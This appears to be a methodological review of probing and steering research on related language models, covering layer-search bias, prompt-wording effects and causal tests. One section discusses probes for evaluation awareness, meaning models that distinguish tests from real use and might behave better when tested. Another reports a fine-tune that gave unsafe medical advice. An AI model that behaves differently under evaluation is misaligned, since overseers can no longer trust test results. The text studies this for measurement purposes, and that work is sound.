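|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 256 on the chat model, reused on the base model | 8.4 | 0 | 8.4 |
| The same, with 10 effective settings | 4.6 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Best of 256 on the chat model, best of 10 on the base model | 8.4 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Best of 256 on each model | 8.4 | 8.4 | 0 |
| Chosen on old data, measured on new data | 0 | 0 | 0 |

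Searching the same number of settings in both models still makes the vector look effective in both, and it removes the false difference only if the two models' scores are equally noisy. If the base model's standard error were 4 points, its best score out of 256 would average 11.2 points, and the base model would look more steerable than the chat model.

Reusing one model's best setting on related models can mislead even without noise, because the models may be most sensitive at different layers. The OLMo base model's accuracy fell by 52 points when researchers moved an injection from layer 0 to layer 6.

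### Probes for evaluation awareness

These choices can matter a lot in research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. A model that recognises a test could behave better during it, so several groups have looked for signs of recognition in models' activations. At each layer, they average the activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that suggest ordinary use, then subtract one average from the other. They use the resulting direction as a probe on a second set of labelled examples.

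They measure the probe's success with AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen example from one class scores higher than a randomly chosen example from the other. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect separation, and 0 is perfect separation with the classes reversed. Because either orientation shows that the classes differ, the usual score ignores the sign and takes the best layer:

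score = max over layers ℓ of |AUROC(ℓ) − 0.5|

The score is the largest distance between any layer's AUROC and 0.5, so AUROCs of 0.3 and 0.7 both give 0.2. The score can't be negative, and searching more layers can only raise it. The most common test set has 200 examples of each class, so with no signal, a single layer's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03. A search over the equivalent of ten independent layers would then give a score of roughly 0.05 by chance.

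Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, calculated this score for 15 chat models from the Gemma, Phi, GPT-OSS and Llama families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They report that the score rises with model size as a power law. They left out the Qwen models, whose scores did not rise with size, and pointed to earlier reports that Qwen had seen benchmark data in training. Whatever the reason, leaving out a family that contradicts a trend makes the trend look stronger. They also tried three chat templates on one 20-billion-parameter model, and the default template gave a much higher score than the other two.

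*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. The best AUROC fell with size in Gemma 2, from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion, and went up and down in Qwen. The main finding is that the position of the best layer changes with model size. In Qwen, it was 96% to 97% of the way through the network at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but only 2% to 3% at 14 and 32 billion. It also moved earlier in the largest Gemma model.

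The two studies therefore disagree about whether larger models have higher scores. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how much such a trend depends on the wording of the prompts. Noël wrote six descriptions of a test and six of ordinary use, and put each before the same tasks. Pairing each test description with each description of ordinary use gives 36 directions per model. The table shows three of them for four sizes of Qwen 2.5. All three use the same test description, a trial in which human supervisors monitor the model, but different descriptions of ordinary use.

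| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A production service handling an app's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher could have chosen any of these descriptions in good faith and, depending on the choice, reported that evaluation awareness rises with size, falls with size or is unrelated to it. Of the 36 correlations, 21 were positive and 15 were negative.

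A correlation across four models can look stronger than the scores justify. For the private chat, the −0.82 comes entirely from the smallest model, since the other three scores are within 0.002 of each other. But each wording has a fairly stable trend that isn't just noise from the choice of test examples. When Noël split the examples in half and recalculated all 36 trends on each half, the two sets correlated at 0.78, which corresponds to about 0.87 for the full set. The correlations also ranged from clearly negative to almost perfectly positive across six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo 2, although 67% and 83% of them, respectively, were positive.

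Noël concludes that the two earlier studies disagree because of wording. That is possible but not established, because both studies seem to have built their directions from the same collection of about 200 prompt pairs. They tested different models and may have laid out the prompts differently, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

### How much of the score comes from the model

Noël used generalizability theory, a statistical method that divides the variance in a score among the choices that went into it, to find out what the score measures. Among the four Qwen 2.5 models, only 0.8% of the variance came from differences between models that held across wordings and test examples.

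A small share could simply mean that the four models are alike. The bigger problem for comparisons is the interaction between model and wording, because it means that different wordings put the models in a different order. The reliability of a comparison between models depends on the number of wordings, *k*, and the number of sets of test examples, *n*:

reliability = M / (M + W/*k* + I/*n* + R/(*k* · *n*))

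M is the variance between models, W is the variance from the interaction of model and wording, I is the variance from the interaction of model and test examples, and R is the remaining error. A reliability of 1 would mean that differences between models never depend on the wording or the examples.

With one wording, the reliability was 0.018. More test examples would hardly help, though a team that wants a more precise comparison would naturally collect them. Even an unlimited number would raise the reliability only to 0.021, because they don't reduce W, which was 13.4 times as large as I. An unlimited number of wordings would raise it to 0.541.

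In a wider design, Noël also tested 12 versions of the calculation that all fit the published description. They differed in which layers they searched, whether they counted blank tokens, whether they cut off long prompts, and how the prompt file marked the end of a line. These unstated choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source. During the project, line endings alone reversed the sign of one of the main results. Two of the published files of layer scores also have their axes swapped compared with the others, and the sign of the published size trend depends on which arrangement the researchers intended.

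The exact shares may not apply to other models or prompts, because they come from four models and from wordings that one person designed. The model's share was 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo 2, but in all three families the interaction between model and wording was larger than the model's own share.

### Which claims survived reanalysis

Noël rechecked some of the claims made by Manek and by Chaudhary and colleagues, using data they had released. Chaudhary and colleagues had reported that scores rise with model size, and this trend remained after Noël estimated how high each model would score from the search over layers alone and subtracted that from its score. The correlation with size fell only from +0.600 to +0.561, because searching raised scores by chance about as much in small models as in large ones.

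That check covers only one of the possible errors. Noël did not test other wordings on these 15 models, and a control for the direction would have required running all of them, including models with up to 70 billion parameters. The exclusion of the Qwen models also remains a problem. Contaminated training data should raise a small model's score whatever the wording, but in Noël's tests, small Qwen models outscored large ones under 18 of the 36 wordings. This doesn't rule out contamination, but it shows that the pattern that led to their exclusion can depend on the prompt.

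The shift in depth that Manek reported is no longer an established result. Noël resampled the test examples and recorded which layer scored best each time. The best layer typically moved across 26% of the network, and in the worst case across 83%. Many layers score almost the same, so a small change in the data can move the best layer a long way while hardly changing the best score. The shift in Qwen is larger than the typical movement, so it may well be real, but the position of a single best layer is too unstable to show it. Reporting how often each layer scores best would be more informative.

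Noël also tested how well directions score when they contain no information about evaluation. The released prompts pair an "evaluation" answer with a "deployment" answer to the same question. Noël randomly swapped the two labels within each pair and kept the rest of the procedure the same. The resulting content-free directions reached 70% to 116% of the scores Manek published for four Qwen models. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score was 0.190, while the content-free directions averaged 0.220 with one prompt layout and 0.203 with another.

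The test set is the more likely cause of scores that high. Searching over layers can't explain them, since chance would give only about 0.05. The set's "test" examples are multiple-choice questions about the model's situation, and its "ordinary" examples are real user requests. A classifier that only counts words separates them with an AUROC of 0.993. The two classes differ in so many ways that almost any direction separates them to some extent.

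The comparison with content-free directions also depends on how the prompts are laid out. The notebook Manek released contains two layouts, with no record of which one produced the published scores. One model scored at least two standard deviations above the content-free average with one layout, and two other models did so with the other layout.

Manek acknowledges several of these limits. The paper uses only one test set, covers some families thinly, and has no Qwen model between 7 and 14 billion parameters, the range in which Qwen's best layer seems to jump. Manek also notes that a probe shows what can be recovered from a model's activations, not what the model uses, and doesn't attribute the differences between families to architecture, because the families also differ in data and alignment training. Manek tested the Qwen models for contamination instead of excluding them, and found no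 sign that they had memorised the test set.

Prompt wording could also affect comparisons between sibling models. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested the base, SFT, DPO and Think versions of two Olmo 3 models. They plotted the AUROC at every layer, repeated the test on ten samples of examples, and included a random direction as a control. The base models already separated tests from ordinary conversations to some degree. SFT improved this separation, and later training left it about the same. The directions from the three post-trained versions were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998. Their similarity to the base model's direction was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one.

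The design avoids relying on a single best layer, but it uses only one set of 16 prompt pairs. In each pair, one prompt says "You are talking to a real user" and the other says "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The ten repetitions varied the test examples but not the prompts, so the error bands don't include variation from wording. Post-trained models have been trained on much more text that tells them who they are talking to, so a different wording might narrow or widen the gap between them and the base model, which Heidari and colleagues attribute to SFT.

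### Three other searches

In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) studied six models of electroencephalogram (EEG) data, which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They trained probes at every stage of each model to test whether an internal layer carried more information than the final one, and compared choosing the best layer on the test data with choosing it on separate validation data. Choosing on test data raised the best score by 0.034 on average, and by 0.191 in one case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, the internal layer chosen on test data scored better than the final layer, while the one chosen on validation data scored worse.

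For example, one model's best internal layer for detecting Alzheimer's disease seemed to beat the final layer by 0.006. The internal layer chosen using validation data was worse than the final layer by 0.139. Selection on validation data can also yield a poor layer, so this result doesn't show that every internal layer was worse. The test set for this task contained only four people, so the choice was bound to be noisy. In 11 comparisons, an internal layer chosen using validation data still beat the final one. The largest advantage, 0.202, also appeared in an untrained copy of the network, so Jeon and colleagues attribute it to the architecture of the early stages rather than to pretraining.

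*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) studied how Mistral 7B predicts survey answers for different demographic groups. In one experiment, Robbani replaced the activations for one group's identity with another group's, one layer at a time, and measured how far the prediction moved towards the second group's real answers. The search covered 32 layers for six kinds of group, such as combinations of race and religion.

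For three of the six kinds of group, the layer with the largest average shift did not pass a correction for the search. In two of those cases, another layer with a smaller but steadier shift passed, and in the third, no layer did. Reporting the largest shift would have pointed to the wrong layer all three times. The 240 measurements for each kind of group came from only 12 pairs of groups, and when Robbani applied a stricter test that treated the pair as the unit, no layer passed the correction for any kind of group.

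One result from that experiment shows how much a search can weaken the evidence for an effect. For combinations of race and political ideology, the effect was strongest at layer 11, with a p-value of 0.066 when that layer was treated as the best of 32. Earlier results had already singled out layer 11, and treating it as chosen in advance gave the same measurement a p-value of 0.002.

In the third case, the blog post *Same recipe, different curves*, bamdad steered three models towards formal language at increasing strengths. In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect peaked at a moderate strength and then reversed as the text broke down. In Llama-3.1-8B, it kept rising until the text broke down, and the best usable strength was about 3.6 times as high. The post attributes this difference to architecture. To check that the steering vectors weren't the cause, bamdad extracted each one several times from different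 subsets of the data, and the versions agreed well in both models. That makes a faulty vector less likely but can't separate architecture from training, because Qwen and Llama differ in both.

The post is more convincing about a false negative. Mistral-7B's formality score hardly moved at any strength, but this can't show whether the model resists steering, because the vector was unstable. When bamdad extracted it again from different subsets, the cosine similarities between versions were −0.81, −0.29 and +0.69. A vector for positive sentiment was stable in the same model (0.95) and worked. bamdad claims that more data could not fix the formality vector, but reports Mistral's result only for 70% of the 69 example pairs. At that level, Qwen's vector was also much less stable than it was with more data.

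### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to choose the setting on one part of the data and report the score on another. This makes the score less precise. In the invented steering example, using half the prompts for each purpose would raise the standard error of the final score from 3 to about 4.2 points. Researchers can recover much of the lost precision by swapping the two halves and averaging the results. They also have to split the data by the right unit. If the claim is about steering in general, for example, the final test has to use new concepts, not just new prompts about the old ones.

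The data used to choose a layer can also affect the conclusion. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise unanswerable questions and tested whether a probe trained on one kind of question worked on another. When they chose one layer for its average performance on four datasets, transfer was poor enough in four of six models to meet their criterion for separate representations. When they chose the layer using only the dataset that trained each probe, all six models met it. Adding two more datasets moved the shared best layer in three of the six models, in one case from layer 20 to layer 29. Researchers therefore need to fix the selection rule, as well as the split, before seeing the results.

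If there is too little data to split, a permutation test can correct for the search. Researchers shuffle the labels many times, repeat the whole search after each shuffle, and record the best score. The p-value is

*p* = (1 + number of shuffles with a best score at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

Each shuffle must be the same at every layer and strength to preserve the correlation between settings. To compare sibling models tested on the same prompts, researchers can randomly choose, for each prompt, whether to swap the two models' results at all settings, then recalculate the difference between their best scores.

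A permutation test usually requires no new runs of the model, because researchers can reuse the saved activations or results. Its main drawback is that real effects must be larger to count as significant. In the invented example, a single setting chosen in advance must score about 4.9 points to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, while the best of 256 independent settings must score about 10.6. When Robbani mapped how Mistral represents groups, the best correlation among 1,024 attention heads exceeded a threshold in 5% of shuffles, and that threshold ranged from 0.34 to 0.46 depending on the kind of group. Without this comparison, a reader might take a correlation of 0.4 as good evidence. A permutation test can't correct for a biased prompt or an unsuitable test set, because it accounts only for the choices included in the search.

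Researchers who have already measured every layer can publish the full curve for both siblings with almost no extra work. Readers can then see whether the two models differ across a broad range of layers or only at one peak. But correlation between layers makes the curves harder to interpret. In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) tested a common rule that places the start of a signal at the first of three consecutive layers above a threshold. On artificial data where the signal began at stage 20, the rule placed the start at stage 1.

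The same thing happened with a real protein-structure model when the labels were shuffled. The three-layer rule found a signal in 12% to 17% of the curves, although its threshold should have allowed only 5%. Requiring five consecutive layers lowered the rate to 4–7%. Correlation between layers makes the best of many scores less extreme, but it makes long runs of high scores more common, because the neighbours of a layer that scores high by chance tend to score high too.

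Using several prompts takes more work, because someone has to write them and run every model on each one. Noël estimates that about nine wordings would give a reliability of 0.80, a conventional standard, if models differ as much as the published scores suggest. With the smaller differences measured in Qwen 2.5, no number of wordings would be enough. For OLMo 2, the estimate was ten wordings. Both the descriptions of tests and those of ordinary use need to vary, because changing either can reverse the trend.

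The calculation is simpler for two sibling models. Researchers can run both on every prompt wording and calculate the standard error from the spread of the differences between their scores. If the difference has a standard deviation of 6 points across wordings, testing nine wordings reduces the standard error to 2 points. With only one wording, it stays at 6 points however many test examples the team collects, and the team can't detect the variation between wordings.

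Writing more prompts also gives researchers more chances to choose a favourable one, so they should report every prompt. Noël describes two such mistakes in the same project. An early version recommended leaving the first and last layers out of the search, a rule based on the same results it improved. Noël withdrew it after a test on new wordings showed no clear benefit. In another analysis, Noël changed a threshold after seeing that the results had missed it, then returned to the original one.

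Finally, researchers should search each sibling equally and use strengths that are comparable across models. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured how well vectors for concepts such as Paris steered five sizes of Qwen3. With an unadjusted vector and a fixed layer and strength, steering seemed to improve steadily with size. But at the same nominal strength, the added vector's length varied across models from 12% to 27% of the model's typical activation length, with no clear relation to size. They therefore made the added vector *c* times as long as a typical activation, the same scaling that Rubin and colleagues used with OLMo.

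At one hand-picked layer and value of *c*, the share of concepts that passed the steering test still ranged from 25% to 88% across models. When the layer and strength were chosen separately for each model, using concepts other than those tested, the share ranged from 71% to 100%, and the average effect no longer had a significant trend with model size. It rose by 0.31 per doubling in size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to +0.73, so a moderate increase is still possible.

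Equal search means running the full sweep on every sibling model, which can take a lot of compute when each setting requires new text. It also gives each model its own best layer and strength, so the comparison shows how steerable each model can be, not how the models respond to the same intervention. A team that wants to know whether post-training changed a particular layer should choose that layer before seeing either model's results, and also report both models at that layer.

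## Tests of whether a measured property affects what the model does

Suppose a team searches a base model and its chat version equally, tests both on new data and varies the prompts, and a probe still reads some property much better in the chat model. The chat model's activations then contain more of that information in a form the probe can read. But a probe picks up anything that correlates with its labels, so the model's later layers may not use that information.

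Robbani compared the distances between demographic groups in Mistral 7B's activations with the distances between the same groups' real survey answers. At the best attention heads, the two sets of distances correlated at up to 0.63, after a correction for having searched for the best heads. Yet replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed the model's predicted answers by less than 2% of their error. The clearest causal effect was for combinations of race and political ideology, which were among the kinds of group whose arrangement matched the surveys least.

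### Where a model stores a fact and where editing it works

Researchers first ran into this problem when trying to edit facts. They used causal tracing, the kind of activation patching that Yahia and colleagues later applied to stereotypes, to find the layers that carry a fact. They then edited the weights in those layers, assuming that a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested that assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. For each fact, they calculated two scores at several layers:

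tracing effect = (*p* restored − *p* noised) / (*p* original − *p* noised)

edit success = (*q* after − *q* before) / (1 − *q* before)

Here *p* is the probability of the true answer and *q* is the probability of a false answer that the edit is meant to install. If tracing finds the right place to edit, edit success should rise with the tracing effect. At layer 6, the usual layer for editing this model, the two correlated at −0.13, and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

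Those percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. The edits succeeded more than 96% of the time on average at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Still, the edits worked well even at layers where tracing had found little, which is the practical lesson. Hase and colleagues then designed an editing task that closely resembles tracing, in which the edit has to restore the true answer despite noise over the subject. Tracing predicted success on that task, but much less well than the choice of layer did.

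Later results depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Tracing scores and editing success correlated at 0.98 across layers in one model and at 0.33 in the other. Even within one model, *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the sentence. A difference of a few layers between a base model and its chat version could therefore come from the wording alone. *Moir* (2026) still chose its editing layers by tracing base and instruct versions of three architectures, but it selected a range of seven layers, which should make the exact peak less important.

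A successful edit doesn't show where a behaviour is located. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, used probes for truthfulness to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads. Steering vectors at those heads made the model more truthful, while vectors at random heads often did nothing. But when they optimised the edit for each set of heads, the random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones. They also edited 24 randomly picked heads one at a time. Five of these edits worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model for truthfulness, though none of the five heads had high probe accuracy. The same activations determined both the choice of heads and the original vectors, so the chosen heads may have done better at first because their vectors were better.

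### The best layer to read and the best layer to steer

In a 2026 experiment, an independent researcher built a direction for "pro-human values" in the OLMo 3 32B base model, using 135 pairs of more and less considerate responses. The direction separated held-out examples perfectly at all five layers tested (16, 24, 32, 40 and 48 of 64), so probe accuracy gave no reason to prefer any one layer. Steering worked cleanly at layer 24, but at layer 32 it worked only at moderate strength, and at layers 40 and 48 it did almost nothing. The steering results are provisional because human raters had not finished judging the text.

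Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, found a similar gap in models that process text, audio and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, their emotion probes worked best at the last layer. Adding a vector for joy there raised the joy score of the model's text by 0.02, the same as a random vector of equal size. Adding joy vectors at four earlier layers raised it by 0.55. They call this a 26-fold difference, but it compares one layer with four. Adding a vector at layer 18 alone raised the score by 0.15, with a confidence interval that just included zero.

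They also call the best depth for steering an "architectural invariant" because it fell between 48% and 74% of the way through all three models they tested. That range is wide, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of architecture from those of training.

The best direction can differ as well as the best layer. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of directions:

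*w* ∝ (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the average activations of two classes, such as true and false statements. Σ describes how much activations vary within each class, and *I* is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, *w* points along Δμ. As λ shrinks, *w* turns away from dimensions in which examples of the same class vary a lot.

In an invented example with two dimensions, the classes differ by 1 unit in each, but the variance within a class is 9 in the first dimension and 1 in the second. With λ at zero, the direction is proportional to (1/9, 1). It makes a good probe because it gives little weight to the noisy first dimension. But the concept changes both dimensions equally, so steering along this direction would leave out most of the change in the first.

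Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three chat models. They compared directions at strengths that disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally, so that no direction would appear more effective just because it disturbed the model more. The directions that worked best for steering were closer to Δμ than those that worked best for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

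Probe scores can still help to choose a layer to steer. In *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), steering at the layer where two classes of activations separated best gave a median of 83% of the improvement available at the best layer. Trying the three layers with the best separation gave 97%, with 15 steered runs instead of 110. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found no such rule in speech models, where probe accuracy and the benefit of steering correlated across layers at 0.64 in one set-up and 0.004 in another. Probes can shorten the list of layers to try, but steering is still needed to find out whether any of them work.

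### What instruction tuning does to readable information

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, measured behaviour and internal information on the same 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who leaves, while in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John. They scored each model in three ways, and chance is 0.5 for all of them:

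- behaviour is how often the model gives the right name a higher probability when asked, averaged over two question formats;
- output readout is how often the logit lens ranks the right name higher, at the best layer;
- the probe ceiling is the accuracy of the best linear probe, over all layers and five choices of token positions.

| Model | Behaviour | Output readout | Probe ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
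| Llama 3.2 1B base | 0.573 | 0.688 | 0.812 |
| Llama 3.2 1B instruct | 0.510 | 0.583 | 0.625 |
| Qwen3 0.6B base | 0.594 | 0.708 | 0.938 |
| Qwen3 0.6B instruct | 0.510 | 0.667 | 0.833 |

According to the abstract, instruction tuning harms the use of information more than its encoding. This fits the Qwen pair, where behaviour fell by 14% and the probe ceiling by 11%. In the Llama pair, however, behaviour fell by 11% and the ceiling by 23%. If tuning had only stopped Llama from using what it encoded, the ceiling would have stayed near 0.812, so the information itself seems to have become harder to read.

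These percentages are misleading, though, because they are measured from zero, while chance is 0.5. Llama's behaviour score fell from 0.073 above chance to 0.010, a loss of 86%, and its probe ceiling fell from 0.312 above chance to 0.125, a loss of 60%. Measured this way, behaviour fell more than the probe ceiling in both families. But the behaviour scores had almost no room to fall further, so neither calculation reliably shows which fell more.

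The sample is too small to support much more. Llama's probe ceiling drops by the equivalent of nine sentences, and its behaviour score by an average of three. The readout and the ceiling, unlike behaviour, are also each the best of many scores, which biases them upward. If 16 independent layers carried no signal, the best of them would still average about 0.63 on 48 sentences, slightly above the instruct model's ceiling. Real layers are not independent, which lowers this figure, but the search also covered token positions, which raises it. The instruct model may therefore be close to chance on all three measures.

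The probes may also give the right answer by recognising the verb "promised", even if the model doesn't represent who will leave. When Lu and colleagues tested probes on verbs left out of training, the probes for "promised" sentences generalised well in Qwen3 14B Instruct but not in the six smaller models, including both Llamas.

In the 14B model, the probe ceiling on these sentences was 1.000, while behavioural accuracy in one question format was only 0.583. But averaging the results over both orders of the options gave an accuracy of 0.94 to 0.96 on the same kind of sentence. Behavioural results, like probe results, depend on the prompt, so much of that gap may come from the question format.

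### Whether activations contain more than the output

Sometimes a probe reads information that the model's output already reveals. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, however, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) picked the right multiple-choice answer more often by using a probe than by taking the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. The probe was a direction, computed from 50 questions by subtracting the average activation on wrong answers from the average on right ones. Its advantage was 10 to 32 percentage points on science questions and 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

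Comparing the probabilities of exact answer wordings is only one way to use a model's output, and it worked poorly on these questions, with accuracies between 29% and 48%. Armstrong and colleagues also used the direction to pick the best of five answers that a model had written. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's usual answer and 46.7% for a perfect choice among the five. The team attributes the result to the different answer format, which may be right, but the direction still didn't improve the model's output.

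Comparisons with stronger baselines have found only small gains from using activations. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to an error detector that already used information from the output, which raised the AUROC by 0.002 to 0.004 on one task and by 0.03 to 0.06 on another. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 points over features of the prompt, which was within the noise. That paper suggests that activations must reflect whether a model will refuse, because the model's own computation determines this, but that whether an answer is correct depends partly on facts outside the model.

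*Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that linear models trained on language models' activations often estimated less common economic statistics better than the language models' written answers did. The linear models learned from a few dozen labelled examples, so part of their advantage may come from the labels.

A team that finds a stronger correctness signal in one model than in a related model should check whether the first model's output is also more informative, for example by using Carmichael's correction for output confidence.

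### Steering methods in other model families

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, whereas the original studies had used only a few models. Many of the models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

The decoding method DoLa favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. Its developers reported that it makes Llama 1 more truthful, but Da Silva and colleagues found an error in how the original study calculated its scores. With the error corrected and the best settings found for each model, DoLa still raised Llama 1 7B's score on TruthfulQA from 26% to 32%, and Pythia 6.9B's from 23% to 26%. Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B did not improve on this measure, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 44% to 39%.

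Most of these families differ in both architecture and training, so Llama 1 and Llama 2 are the most informative pair. Their 7-billion-parameter versions have almost the same architecture, apart from the length of text they can handle, but DoLa helped only Llama 1. Whether DoLa works therefore probably depends on something in their training.

Probes seem to transfer between models better than steering vectors do. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit a linear map between the activations of models from different families. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Transferred steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect than probes did in 11 of 12 pairs, although nine pairs were inconclusive by the preset thresholds. Two models can therefore appear to share a property when researchers probe for it but differ when researchers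 try to change it by steering.

### Four confirmations, in order

A team that has found an internal difference between sibling models can test it in four steps. Each step takes more resources than the last and supports a stronger claim.

1. Repeat the measurement on new examples and prompts, with the layer and strength already fixed. This guards against differences created by the search, but it doesn't show that the model uses the information.
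2. Change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes more than it does with random directions of equal size. A positive result shows that this direction can affect behaviour. It doesn't show that the direction explains the difference between the siblings, since a strong vector can produce behaviour that neither model normally shows.
3. Transplant the property by copying activations from one sibling to the other. The transplant should give the behaviour to the model that lacks it or remove it from the model that has it. If it does, the copied activations carry at least part of the difference between the two models.
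4. Measure the effect on an ordinary task that nobody designed around the property, as Zhou did with school mathematics. This shows whether the property matters in normal use and whether the intervention damages other abilities.

Transplants are easiest between models that share a pretraining run, because their activations usually remain compatible. Transplants between models from separate runs may require a rotation first, as Chang and colleagues found with refusal directions.

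In 2026, an independent researcher used the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to repair a version that had learned to give bad medical advice through fine-tuning. The researcher ran both models on the same prompt and copied the outputs of selected attention heads from the original into the fine-tuned model. The method adapts function vectors, which combine the outputs of a few attention heads to carry a task from one prompt to another. A search over 1,008 parts of the network selected 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19. A language model then judged answers to 36 new questions without being told which version had written them.

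| Version | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned, 17 heads copied from the original | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned, three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Fine-tuned, one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Fine-tuned, told to be safe | 10 | 3 | 23 |

The transplant removed nearly all the unsafe answers, and accuracy on easy science questions stayed at 100%. The difference that fine-tuning made therefore passes mostly through the 17 heads, but it may have originated elsewhere. The parts whose weights changed most were not those that most affected behaviour (rank correlation −0.17), and the copied outputs also reflect everything the original model computed in earlier layers.

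The researcher also tried to make the original model unsafe by adding a direction taken from the difference between the two models. This looked successful when measured by logits on multiple-choice questions, but it had little effect on written answers. The model's preference for safe multiple-choice answers fell from 25.1 logits to −0.2, compared with 19.9 with a random direction of the same size. Only two of 15 written answers were unsafe, compared with none before the change and one with the random direction.

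The repair copied 17 heads, while the attempt to install the behaviour added a single direction. The researcher did not copy the fine-tuned model's heads into the original, so the results don't show that the bad advice is easier to remove than to install. They also come from one fine-tuning run per model and few questions.

### When an intervention fails

A failed intervention doesn't prove that a property is absent or unused. The vector may be poor, as with Mistral's unstable vector for formality, or the intervention may have been applied at the wrong layer.

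Lu and colleagues got different results from two interventions on Qwen3 0.6B Instruct. They first added the probe's direction at the layer where the probe worked best, at strengths up to five times the normal variation in the activations. This changed none of the model's 18 wrong answers about "promised" sentences. They then copied in whole activations from other sentences. At layer 26, ten layers after the probe's best layer, activations from sentences of the right kind corrected the model's answers 37 percentage points more often than those from mismatched sentences. The first result alone would have suggested that the model doesn't use this information.

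They conclude that instruction tuning delays the point where the information becomes usable by about ten layers. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because the four models they patched this way included only one pair of siblings, and each peak is the best result from a sweep over few sentences.

Later layers may also cancel an intervention. *Stories in Space* (2026) added a happiness direction at one layer and used probes to follow its effect, which faded within a few layers and did not change the model's behaviour. Steering a range of layers made the effect last to the output. The paper suggests that the single-layer effect may have faded because of self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for a disturbance. Similarly, deleting an attention head that the model normally uses can have no effect on the output if a backup head takes over.

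Even an unrelated setting can produce a false negative. When the researcher who repaired Qwen tried the same method on Llama 3.1 8B, it barely worked at first because the search rejected any head that changed the science score by more than a fixed limit, which suited Qwen but was too strict for Llama. After the researcher loosened the limit, the search selected 14 parts of the network, and safe answers rose from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original Llama. Without that adjustment, the failure could have been mistaken for a difference between the two architectures.

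A team can make a negative result more informative with a positive control, such as steering the same model at the same layer with a vector known to work there for another concept. It can also check that the change reaches later layers, try several layers at once, and copy whole activations as well as adding a vector. The confidence interval shows which effect sizes the result rules out. When Wang, Dang and colleagues steered at the last layer, the interval for the joy score ran from −0.08 to +0.13, which rules out an effect as large as the 0.55 from four earlier layers, but not a small one.

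A comparison of sibling models needs a positive control that works in both. If a vector steers the chat model but not the base model, and no other vector steers the base model under the same prompts, the failure may be unrelated to the property under study.
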